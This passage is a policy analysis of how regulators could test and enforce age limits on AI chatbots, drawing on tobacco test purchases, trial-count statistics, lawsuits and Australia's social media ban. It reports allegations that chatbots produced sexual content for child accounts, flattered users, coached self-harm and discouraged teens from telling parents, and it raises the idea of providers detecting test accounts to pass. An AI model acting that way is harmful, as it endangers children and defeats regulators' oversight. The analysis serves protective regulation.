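| Scotland, 2024/25 | Tobacco | 251 | 14% | Chartered Trading Standards Institute |
| Scotland, 2024/25 | Vapes | 662 | 20% | Chartered Trading Standards Institute |
| England, 2024 | Vapes | 1,199 | 27% | Convenience Store |
| Arizona, fiscal year 2025 | Tobacco and nicotine | Not given | 13.6% | Arizona Attorney General's Office |
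| Indiana, 2025 | Tobacco and vapes | Not given | 10.5% | Prevention Insights |
| North Dakota, survey for fiscal year 2026 | Tobacco | 373 | 8.6% | North Dakota Health and Human Services |

Synar surveys use random samples, as the California Department of Public Health's *2025 California Synar Tobacco Purchase Survey* (2025) describes, while British officers often test shops where they expect trouble. The results therefore don't show that American shops are more careful. In Lincolnshire, 13 of 33 attempts to buy vapes in 2025 succeeded, according to Lincolnshire County Council's *Shops failed underage vape sale test purchases* (2026). The 13 sales came from only 10 shops, so the officers must have gone back to some of them.

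Test results also depend on the volunteer. *New Test Purchasing Reveals Alarming Youth Access to Nicotine Vapes in Hackney*, from Hackney Council, reports that a sixteen-year-old bought vapes in 27 of 44 attempts. Barking and Dagenham Council, also in London, sent volunteers aged 14 and 15 to 25 premises in February 2026, and only one sold to them. The gap is probably partly due to how old the volunteers looked. Anyone setting a pass mark for chatbots will therefore have to set the testers' ages as well.

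Few failures lead to the heaviest penalties. GB News counted 433 British shops that failed vape tests in 2025 and 98 that authorities prosecuted for illegal vape sales, though many authorities didn't reply to its requests. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Tobacco Regulation Activities* gives more complete figures for the year to September 2025. The agency inspected about 119,000 shops. It sent 11,600 warning letters and sought 3,400 money penalties over minors' access, and it issued 29 orders to stop selling tobacco. A first violation generally brings a letter and a later one a money penalty. Five or more repeated violations within 36 months can lead to a no-sale order. Fees on tobacco companies pay for all of this, and a similar arrangement would suit chatbots.

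### Test accounts for a chat product

Each shop test covers one shop, but a test of a chatbot covers a product that may have millions of users. A regulator could run the test from a single office, but would first have to define a failure. If the law keeps minors off the product entirely, any open-ended conversation is a failure. If the law allows a restricted version, the product fails when it supplies something that version is meant to exclude, such as romantic role play.

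The regulator would need four kinds of account, because an age limit can break down at different points.

| Account | What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated minor | Enters a fourteen-year-old's date of birth | Refusal or the restricted version |
| Minor posing as an adult | Enters an adult's date of birth, then tries the age check | The check stops her |
| Implied minor | Passes the check as an adult, then writes as a Year 10 pupil | A new check or the restricted version |
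| Genuine adult | Tells the truth and uses the product normally | The adult version |

If volunteers gave their real ages, as they do in British shop tests, the tests would measure only the first row. A fourteen-year-old who does this shows whether the provider acts on what users tell it, but the main weakness is that children lie. Testers must therefore be allowed to give false ages.

Only the test in the second row requires real minors, because a face check has to be tested on real faces. The minors can stop as soon as they know whether the check has let them through, so no child has to take part in a sexual conversation to test whether the chatbot will have one. Adults or software can do the rest of the testing.

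Testers should continue the test after the provider asks for proof of age. When the consumer group Which? sent teenagers to eight London vape shops, five sold to them. Some assistants asked for identification, heard that the teenager had none and sold the vape anyway. An app could fail in the same way by requesting a selfie and then letting the user skip it.

The implied-minor accounts need the most careful scripts. One remark about exams could come from a teacher, and a provider shouldn't fail the test for ignoring it. A script might start with a vague hint, have the user say "I'm 14" several times, and then give the provider a day to respond. It should also include information the product stores, such as a birthday, because a provider has little excuse for ignoring its own records.

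Without the fourth row, an app could get a perfect score by treating every user as a child and refusing them all.

Test accounts must look like ordinary users' accounts. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and changed how the engine ran. A chatbot provider could similarly detect tests and change how its product responds if every test came from new accounts on the regulator's network. Testers therefore need ordinary phones, home connections and accounts opened over several weeks.

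### How many trials are needed

A chatbot may refuse a request once and agree to the same request an hour later. One trial therefore proves little, except that a failure is possible. Suppose a regulator considers a 5% failure rate acceptable and a 15% rate unacceptable. It runs *n* trials and passes a provider that fails no more than *k* of them. If the trials are independent and the provider's true failure rate is *f*, its chance of passing is

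P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *f*^*i* (1 − *f*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials from *n*. The table gives the two possible mistakes.

| Trials | Most failures allowed | Chance that a 5% provider fails the test | Chance that a 15% provider passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 54% |
| 20 | 2 | 8% | 40% |
| 50 | 4 | 10% | 11% |
| 93 | 8 | 4% | 5% |

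Ten trials are too few, because a provider that fails minors 15% of the time would pass more often than not. At least 93 trials are needed to keep the chance of passing that provider, and the chance of failing one with a true rate of 5%, at or below 5% each. Even then, a provider with a true rate of 10% would pass about four times in ten, so the regulator shouldn't treat a pass as proof that the rate is 5%.

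The 93 trials must also be reasonably independent. If one sixteen-year-old who looks 25 attempts the same face check 93 times, the result mostly shows how the check handles her face. Repeating scripts causes the same problem. If a regulator runs 10 scripts 10 times each, and results from the same script have a correlation of 0.3 (0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match), the 100 trials carry about as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 27, independent ones. Using 93 volunteers or scripts once each is better than repeating a few many times. The same volunteers can test every provider on the market, which spreads the cost.

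Each kind of account needs its own 93 trials and its own result. Otherwise a provider could make up for a poor age check by doing well with users who admit to being fourteen.

The Synar limit of 20% would be too lenient as a pass mark. It applies to all of a state's shops together, and an individual shop still breaks the law with one sale. If 100,000 minors try to access a chatbot and 20% succeed, one company has admitted 20,000. One face-estimation program in the NIST tests passed only about 2% of seventeen-year-olds, so a provider that buys a good check could meet a 5% limit. The limit could be lower for testers aged fourteen, who are easier for software to identify as minors.

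A single failure can't be the standard either, because a provider with a 5% failure rate has a 99% chance of failing at least one trial in 93. If the law treated every failure as an offence, as tobacco law does, almost every provider would be an offender, and the due diligence defence alone would determine which of them were liable.

### Records that help prove the defence

Business Companion's *Tobacco and vapes*, a guide for English traders, recommends that shops train staff and have them sign to confirm that they understood the training. It also recommends till prompts and a log of refused sales that records the date, the time and a description of the customer, with the manager checking that all staff use it. A shop that has refused no sales in a year will have trouble persuading magistrates that it asks for identification.

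A chat provider can keep the equivalent without keeping anyone's passport:

- the number of checks each day, by method, with how many users passed, failed or gave up
- the version of each check in use, its threshold and the test results that justified choosing it
- the provider's own trials with test accounts, including the failures
- reports from parents and users that an account belonged to a minor, and how long the provider took to act
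- each change it made after finding a fault, with the name of the manager who approved it

The daily counts would have shown within hours that a check had been switched off. A company's lawyers will worry most about the record of failures, because a regulator could use it as evidence that the company knew of a problem. A statute could reduce that worry by treating prompt correction as evidence of due diligence. It shouldn't grant immunity, though, because a provider could then document the same fault every month and never fix it.

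The provider can keep full records for its test accounts, since the testers have agreed to this. That would help in New York, where it must delete other users' age-check data.

### From a failed test to a penalty

A £200 penalty per failed test would be trivial for a large provider. Suppose a provider fails 14 of 93 tests, a rate of 15%, and 100,000 minors tried to get in that year. The best estimate is that it admitted 15,000, but with only 93 tests, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 24%. To be fair to the provider, a regulator could use the low end, about 9,000 minors. SB 1119, California's new chatbot law, allows up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, so the maximum penalty would be $45 million. A statute that sets penalties per child should state whether a court may estimate the number of children from test results, because the only alternative is to identify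 them one by one.

A provider that repeatedly fails tests should face something like the order that bans a shop from selling tobacco. A chatbot regulator could require the provider to give every user the restricted version until it passes a new test. This would cost the company money every day, but adults could still use the restricted version. Scottish officers already return to every shop that fails, to give advice or test it again. Chatbots need retesting even after they pass, because a provider can replace the underlying model overnight.

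### Published tests with accounts posing as minors

Campaign groups have run more public tests of this kind than regulators have. In 2025 researchers for two American groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296. The provider had the children's stated ages, so this tested the first row of the account table, which is the easiest to pass.

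The same year, Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford tested Character.AI, Replika and Nomi while posing as teenagers. They found that the companions readily produced sexual material and dangerous advice, and that minors could easily get round the age limits. In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate opened ChatGPT accounts as thirteen-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then sent 60 prompts 20 times each through OpenAI's interface for software developers, and classed 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. Repeating each prompt strengthens the test, but the developer interface has no age check or teen settings, so the 53% reflects the model's behaviour more than that of the product a child would use.

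Companies object that such testers push the chatbot until it misbehaves. Meta dismissed the *Wall Street Journal*'s tests of sexual role play on its platforms as manufactured. The objection somewhat weakens claims about how often ordinary teenagers encounter such content, but it is weaker against a test of an age limit, because a volunteer testing a shop also asks for cigarettes.

All these results are out of date because Character.AI has since ended open-ended chat for minors and OpenAI has introduced age prediction. Nobody can assume that either change works until somebody repeats the tests, preferably with a pass mark announced beforehand.

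### Enforcement against AI providers so far

Australia has gone furthest with rules specific to this problem. Industry codes that eSafety registered in September 2025 have applied to AI companions since March 2026. If a chatbot can produce sexually explicit material or encourage self-harm, its provider must check users' ages before giving them access to that content. The maximum penalty for a breach is A$49.5 million. eSafety could also seek up to A$825,000 a day from a company that ignored one of its October 2025 notices to companion providers.

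A company responds to a notice with its own account of its safeguards, which a regulator still has to verify. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, makes this point in Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* and argues that regulators need the power and technical skill to examine systems themselves.

On 25 November 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a broader Digital Duty of Care, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The lower house had amended the bill to require services to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment doesn't stop children from using chatbots. Testing compliance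 with the amendment will be harder than testing compliance with a ban on sexual content, because a tester may need weeks of conversation to show that a chatbot encourages dependence.

In the UK, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, the operator of an AI "nudification" site, £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to use proper age checks. In January 2026 it began investigating the age checks of Novi, which runs the companion service Joi.com. Both cases depend on the Online Safety Act's rules on pornography, which would not apply to a companion that offers only friendship.

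In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test for harm to minors and enforce their own age limits. The Commission used a power meant for studies, so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

State attorneys general have been more aggressive. In August 2025, 44 of them sent AI companies, including the makers of Chai, Nomi and Replika, a letter warning about sexual conversations with children (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025)). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each followed with a suit in their own state's courts.

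In their complaints, the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). The states want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. OpenAI replied that it has parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to users' ages (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*). Texas sued on similar grounds later that month (Kite, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*), and Oregon had also sued by 17 November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue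 OpenAI over child safety*).

The eight states rely on consumer protection law and public nuisance because they have no equivalent of section 7. A deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public about safety, so a company that promised less might escape it while serving just as many children. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on those statements, but the states will have to prove harm to the public, which is much harder than proving a sale to a fifteen-year-old.

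Some of the factual disputes are simpler. Florida alleges in its complaint that the free version of ChatGPT has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism". In a statement quoted by KRDO, a Colorado television station, OpenAI answers that it predicts users' ages and gives the more protective version to anyone whose age it is unsure of. A regulator with the test accounts described above could find out within weeks how often it does so.

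## Measuring whether minors lose access

A regulator with good test accounts can find out how often a chatbot provider lets in a fourteen-year-old. It still won't know how many fourteen-year-olds have stopped using such products, because a child whom one seller refuses may turn to a friend, a parent or another seller. If sellers refuse a fraction *r* of the minors who want a product, and a fraction *s* of those minors get it some other way, the fraction who go without is

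*r*(1 − *s*).

If sellers refuse 90% of minors and half of those refused find another route, only 45% go without. Test purchases measure the refusal rate, *r*. Tobacco researchers found in the 1990s that this rate can be a poor guide to how many refused minors find another route.

### Massachusetts shops that stopped selling

Nancy Rigotti and colleagues followed six Massachusetts communities for two years in *The Effect of Enforcing Tobacco-Sales Laws on Adolescents' Access to Tobacco and Smoking Behavior* (1997). Three enforced the ban on sales to minors and three similar ones did not. Every six months, minors working for the researchers tried to buy tobacco from every shop. At the start, 68% of the 487 shops sold to them. By the end, 82% of shops in the enforcing communities refused, compared with 45% in the others.

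The researchers also ran three annual surveys of high school pupils and collected 22,021 responses. Pupils under eighteen reported only a small drop in their ability to buy tobacco and no decline in smoking. On both measures, the communities that enforced the law did no better than those that didn't.

This is less surprising given how many shops a teenager could try. The six communities had about 81 shops each on average, so if 18% still sold to minors, a teenager had about 15 to choose from. A teenager who tried four shops at random would have a 55% chance of finding one that would sell (1 − 0.82⁴). The chance falls to 19% if 95% of shops comply and to 4% if 99% do. But local teenagers don't choose at random. Unlike a tester, who is a stranger and tries once, they can go back to an assistant who has already served a friend.

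Sellers that don't comply matter even more with chatbots, because a single careless companion website can serve children anywhere in the country, not just those nearby, as a tobacconist does. A regulator reporting that 95% of providers comply should therefore also report how many minors use the other 5%.

### Why reviewers disagree

In *Youth Access Interventions Do Not Affect Youth Smoking* (2002), Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz pooled the available studies and found no relationship between shops' compliance and teenage smoking. They also looked for a threshold above which compliance began to matter and found none.

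Joseph DiFranza reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Which Interventions Against the Sale of Tobacco to Minors Can Be Expected to Reduce Smoking?* (2012). He argued that programmes reduced smoking when they disrupted the supply to minors, and that many programmes in earlier reviews had not done so. On this view, the Massachusetts study tested a policy that never cut off the supply. This argument could become circular, because a reviewer could dismiss any programme that failed to reduce smoking as insufficiently disruptive. But the distinction is sound if researchers measure minors' access separately from their smoking, as Rigotti and colleagues did.

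Much of the favourable evidence is observational. In *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking*, DiFranza, Savageau and Fletcher (2009) compared American states using a national sample of 16,244 adolescents. After controlling for cigarette prices, restaurant smoking restrictions and anti-tobacco advertising, they found that each extra percentage point of compliance was associated with 2% lower odds of daily smoking. If that relationship is causal, raising compliance from 80% to 90% would cut the odds by about 18%. But states that enforce these laws well may also discourage smoking in ways the study didn't measure.

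The review *Preventing Smoking in Young People* describes an Australian area where the share of shops failing compliance tests fell from 30.8% in 1994 to 8.1% in May 1996, after officials warned shopkeepers and prosecuted some. Monthly smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds fell from 25.9% in 1993 to 17.1% in 1999. Compliance was higher than in Massachusetts, which fits the idea that minors' supply must be almost entirely cut off before smoking falls. But there was no comparison area, so smoking might have fallen anyway.

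Finland's experience also suggests that enforcement matters more than the wording of the ban. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Implications of Raising the Minimum Age of Legal Access* (2015) reports that after a revised law in 2000 made retailers write and carry out a plan to prevent under-age sales, experimental smoking fell among 14- and 16-year-olds, and daily smoking fell later. Another review, *Situation, Impacts, and Future Challenges of Tobacco Control Policies for Youth*, notes that researchers still question whether sales laws reduce youth smoking over the long term.

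Moderate compliance seems to achieve little, and very high compliance probably achieves something. Nobody has established the exact threshold, which will depend on how easily minors can get the product from other people.

### Raising the age limit in England and America

When England raised the tobacco age from sixteen to eighteen in October 2007, 16- and 17-year-olds lost the right to buy, while slightly older people kept it. *Changes in Smoking Prevalence in 16–17-Year-Old Versus Older Adults* (2010), by Jennifer Fidler and Robert West, used household surveys to compare the two groups. Smoking among 16- and 17-year-olds fell from 23.7% to 16.6%, a much larger drop than among older people. The comparison matters because England had also banned smoking in enclosed public places that July, which could have reduced smoking at every age. In *Long-Term Evaluation of the Rise in Legal Age-of-Sale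 of Cigarettes From 16 to 18 in England* (2020), Emma Beard and colleagues found that the share who had ever smoked kept falling faster at 16 and 17 than at 18 to 24.

Christopher Millett and colleagues (2011) found that younger pupils, aged 11 to 15, had about a third lower odds of smoking regularly after the change. It was already illegal for shops to sell to these children before October 2007. One explanation is that they had been getting cigarettes from sixteen-year-olds at their school, who could no longer buy them. The study had no older comparison group, so the smoking ban and the general decline in smoking may account for part of the fall.

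The United States raised the federal minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, after many states had done so on different dates. In *Do Tobacco 21 Laws Work?* (2023), Benjamin Hansen and colleagues compared changes in smoking in states that had raised the age with changes in states that had not yet done so. They estimated that a state law reduced smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds by roughly two to four percentage points. They also found signs of a reduction among 16- and 17-year-olds, who mostly got tobacco from other people.

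These results are better than those from Massachusetts, perhaps because a higher age limit reduces the number of friends who can legally buy tobacco for a minor, as well as preventing some sales. A thirteen-year-old knows more sixteen-year-olds than 21-year-olds. A chatbot with a minimum age of thirteen has the same weakness as the old tobacco limit, since a twelve-year-old's classmates may already be allowed accounts, which they could share.

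### Friends, parents and the proxy-purchase offence

Parliament first acted against adults who buy tobacco for minors in 2014, more than a century after it dropped the idea from the Children Bill. The offence took effect in England and Wales on 1 October 2015. It covers an adult who buys, or tries to buy, tobacco or a vape for someone under eighteen. The maximum fine is £2,500, but an officer can instead offer a fixed penalty, originally £90. Scotland had already created a similar offence in its 2010 Act, which also penalised young buyers.

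Much informal supply falls outside the proxy offence. A nineteen-year-old who buys cigarettes for himself and gives one to a fifteen-year-old at a party has not bought it on her behalf. Nor does the offence apply to a seventeen-year-old who gets served and shares the packet, because he isn't an adult. The offence is also hard to enforce because the shop sees an ordinary adult customer and the child receives the packet somewhere else.

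Much of the supply comes through these routes. In a 2023 survey of British 11- to 17-year-olds by the charity ASH, about half of those who vaped said they got vapes from shops, and nearly as many said other people gave them vapes, with some reporting both. The survey predates the June 2025 ban on disposable vapes, so the proportions may have changed. NHS surveys of English pupils who smoke have long found that regular smokers are more likely to buy their cigarettes, while occasional smokers are more likely to be given them. Stopping shop sales may therefore do more to reduce regular smoking than to prevent a first cigarette.

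### Routes around a compliant chatbot provider

If one provider refuses a minor, she can use a friend's account. A login is in one respect easier to share than a packet of cigarettes, because it doesn't run out. But sharing probably works better for homework than for private conversations, because a companion product stores what its users write. The friend may read what the girl wrote, and the companion's replies to her may draw on what the friend told it, such as details about a boyfriend.

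A parent's login avoids that problem if the parent rarely uses it. Some parents will knowingly share it because they think the age limit is wrong for their child, and others will leave a tablet logged in.

The child might also switch to a less regulated app or website, much like walking to the next shop. Or she might run a model on her own laptop, where no provider can refuse her. That takes more skill and a fairly powerful machine, so it will probably stay rarer than switching apps, although the skill needed keeps falling.

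Switching could leave children worse off. Suppose that a fraction *d* of the minors who lose access to one product move to another that is *k* times as harmful. Total harm rises if

*dk* > 1.

If 40% move to a companion three times as harmful, harm rises by 20%, even though 60% of the minors have stopped. Regulators had less reason to worry about this with cigarettes, because a packet from a careless shop was about as harmful as one from a careful shop. Chatbots vary far more in how harmful they are. Minors have less reason to leave a well-run provider if the law lets it offer them a restricted version, and this lowers *d*.

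### Australia's minimum age for social media

The closest large test of an online duty that falls only on the seller began on 10 December 2025, when Australia started requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, considers ten platforms covered, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The law applies only to accounts, so a child can still watch YouTube without logging in.

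The eSafety Commissioner surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026 (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, and the share who had used one in the past four weeks fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. Children said they used social media just as often as before.

About 13% of all the children had an account at the start and none three months later. Of every thirteen such children, ten were still using a restricted platform without an account and three had stopped. About a quarter of the original account holders lost all their accounts, and about a quarter of those stopped using the restricted platforms, so 6% of the original account holders stopped altogether. This estimate is rough because it rests on about 24 children, some of whom may have closed their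 accounts by choice.

Several independent surveys asked similar questions. In a poll for the Molly Rose Foundation's *Australia's social media ban* (2026), 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds who had held accounts still had at least one. The foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, opposes a similar ban in the UK, but its figure is lower than the roughly 70% that the regulator's own data imply. Greenhalgh's *Majority of teens still using social media despite Federal Government ban* reported a YouGov survey on daily use, and Marketing-Interactive's *Most under-16s still accessing banned social platforms* covered research by the polling company Pureprofile. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes the newest results, from a small study in *JAMA Pediatrics*.

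| Source | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety Commissioner | 803 children aged 10–15 | March–April 2026 | 42% had an account, down from 52% |
| Molly Rose Foundation | 1,050 children aged 12–15 | March 2026 | 54% had an account |
| Greenhalgh | 1,500 children aged 13–15 | May 2026 | 85% used social media daily |
| Marketing-Interactive | 1,025 parents, teachers and young people | About six months after the start | 78% of under-16s used restricted platforms, down from 84% in 2025 |
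| Xinhua | 136 teenagers aged 14–15 | July 2026 | 77% had kept or created an account |

The surveys cover different ages and count different things, so the table doesn't show a trend from March to July. In each survey, though, most teenagers kept some access. Daily use in the *JAMA Pediatrics* study was similar to that of a separate group surveyed in February 2024, but this comparison is weak because much else could have changed in more than two years.

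A count of removed accounts is a poor measure of how many children lost access. On 6 December, Meta said it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to under-16s, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Australia has roughly 1.9 million children aged 10 to 15. If the regulator's first survey is right about how many of them used each platform through their own account, they had only about 650,000 active accounts on the two platforms. Meta may have removed duplicates, dormant accounts, the same children's replacement accounts and some accounts that belonged to adults. Children may also have under-reported the accounts they had.

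### Why so many Australian accounts survived

Most of these children didn't need a clever workaround to keep their accounts. In the regulator's survey, 50% of those who still had an account said that a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said that an age check had got their age wrong. Only 11% said a parent had helped, and 7% had used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Children could give more than one reason. In the Molly Rose Foundation poll, between 7% and 10% of those still on each of the four most popular platforms for which it gave details had a friend or relative set up a new account.

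The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body whose members sell age checks, argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that platforms had barely switched the checks on, so nobody has properly tested the law. The association has a commercial interest in this claim, but the children's answers largely support it. The Australian results are better evidence about a weakly enforced seller duty than about how determined minors behave when sellers comply. If platforms improve, more children will look for other routes, and the share who get a parent's help, now 11%, could well rise.

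The regulator began investigating five platforms in March. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reported at the end of July that the investigations were continuing and that the government planned to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. Britain intends to set a stricter standard from the start. Its online safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the planned ban there would require "highly effective age assurance" instead of reasonable steps, according to Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference*.

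### Where the children went

The share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3% in the eSafety Commissioner's survey, and use of Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Online gaming also became more frequent. Without a comparison group, eSafety could not tell whether the law caused these changes.

The survey found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. This is only weak evidence that a social media ban doesn't drive children to AI companions, because so few children lost social media. The result also concerns movement from social media to AI, while a chatbot law would need evidence on movement between AI products. Researchers could gather that evidence by surveying a product's teenage users before and after a change like Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat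 for minors in November 2025.

Among children who had used social media in the past month, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23% to 33%. Perhaps some children hid their use because of the ban, or some parents assumed the ban had worked. Either possibility would matter more with an AI companion that a child confides in, because a parent who believes the law has dealt with the problem may stop asking.

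### What the comparison group has to do

In the most careful early study of the Australian law, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law began and about three months later. They used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump in behaviour at a cut-off. A teenager a month short of sixteen should be much like one a month past it, except that the law applies only to the younger one. They found no clear jump in either daily social media use or time spent on it.

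That result doesn't rule out a useful effect. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a gap of ten points. The method also measures the effect on children who are almost sixteen, the ones an age check is most likely to let through by mistake.

Away from the cut-off, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over sixteen. That pattern is compatible with some effect, though the groups were small. BMJ Group notes that most of the sample came from one state, New South Wales, and that the data were self-reported. In an accompanying editorial, Amrit Kaur Purba warned against confusing a policy's effectiveness with how well it is implemented.

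The regulator's long-term study has more children but no group unaffected by the law. The eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026) describes a baseline of 4,121 parent–child pairs, with four further surveys over two years. The planned analysis compares children who adhere to the restrictions with those who don't. These groups probably differed already. A child who gave her real date of birth and has strict parents is more likely to lose her account, and may also sleep better for reasons unrelated to the law.

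For a chatbot duty that protects everyone under eighteen, the best main comparison is with minors of the same ages in a similar place without the duty. Comparing people just below and just above the age limit is less convincing at eighteen than at sixteen, because many people leave school, start work or move out around eighteen. Evaluators can compare American states, as researchers did for the tobacco age of 21. New York's chatbot law starts on 1 January 2027, so an evaluator there needs a baseline within weeks. Most duties in California's new law start six months later.

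An evaluator should also survey 18- and 19-year-olds in both states. Suppose the share of minors using a restricted feature, such as romantic role play, falls from 30% to 18% in New York and from 30% to 26% in the comparison state. New York's fall is 8 points larger. If use among 18- and 19-year-olds also falls by 2 points more in New York, something else may have changed there, or the age checks may be turning away young adults. Asking them whether they failed or abandoned a check would help distinguish these explanations. If the checks caused the 2-point difference by wrongly refusing adults, subtracting it from the 8 points would understate the effect on minors.

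National companies can spoil this comparison by giving minors in every state the New York version. Use would then fall in both states, and the law would appear to have had no effect. Running the same test accounts in both states would show whether this had happened. If the products are identical, the evaluator would have to rely on the comparison with young adults, or on one with teenagers in another country where the company has not changed the product.

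### What to measure before and after the duty starts

The same questions should go to the same age groups in both places, at least once before the duty starts and several times afterwards.

| Measure | How to collect it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and restricted replies | Test accounts on each product, including small ones | Shows whether sellers comply |
| Use in the past four weeks, by product | Survey of minors | Shows whether they go without |
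| Whose account they used, and how they got past any check | Survey of minors | Separates a failed check from help by a friend or parent |
| Use of features the law restricts | Survey, with chat records from volunteers | A minor may still use the product lawfully in a restricted version |
| Use of unregulated apps, websites and locally run models | Survey, with device data from volunteers | Detects displacement |
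| Whether the parent knows | Matched survey of parents | Detects hidden use |
| Loneliness, distress, sleep, and whom the child turns to for help | Survey of minors, using established scales | Shows whether losing access helps or harms |
| Failed and abandoned checks among adults | Provider records and a survey of adults | Shows the cost to people entitled to the product |

If a law lets minors keep using a restricted version of a chatbot, a survey can't measure compliance by asking only whether they "use ChatGPT", because minors using the permitted version would also say yes. Many teenagers won't know which version they have, so researchers should ask what the chatbot does, such as whether it plays a romantic partner or remembers last week's conversation.

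Self-reports need an independent check, but the Australian study shows that this is hard to get. Of 3,036 children eligible for tracking software on their phones, 940 agreed along with a parent, 318 installed it and 127 were still taking part at the end of May. The software also records apps but not websites visited in a browser, where a minor might well find an unregulated AI companion. An evaluator should recruit far more volunteers than it needs and ask them directly about websites.

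The sample has to be large too. A study that recruits new people for each wave would need about 2,600 minors per state per wave to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 25% against a comparison state where nothing changes. A study that follows the same children needs fewer at each wave, but some drop out. The eSafety Commissioner expects to lose about half of its sample at each wave, leaving around 500 pairs by the last one. Adding new children would help and also bring in twelve-year-olds who have never known the product without an age limit.

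The follow-up should last for years. In 2011 South Korea banned online gaming for children between midnight and 6 a.m., and time online fell at first. Studies cited by the Molly Rose Foundation found that within four years internet use had risen again and children had gained about a minute and a half of sleep. Stevens, Radunz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the debate*, argue for also tracking indirect effects of the Australian law. For chatbots, those might include changes in schoolwork if a badly drawn rule cuts off homework help, or in calls to helplines if teenagers lose something they used to confide in.
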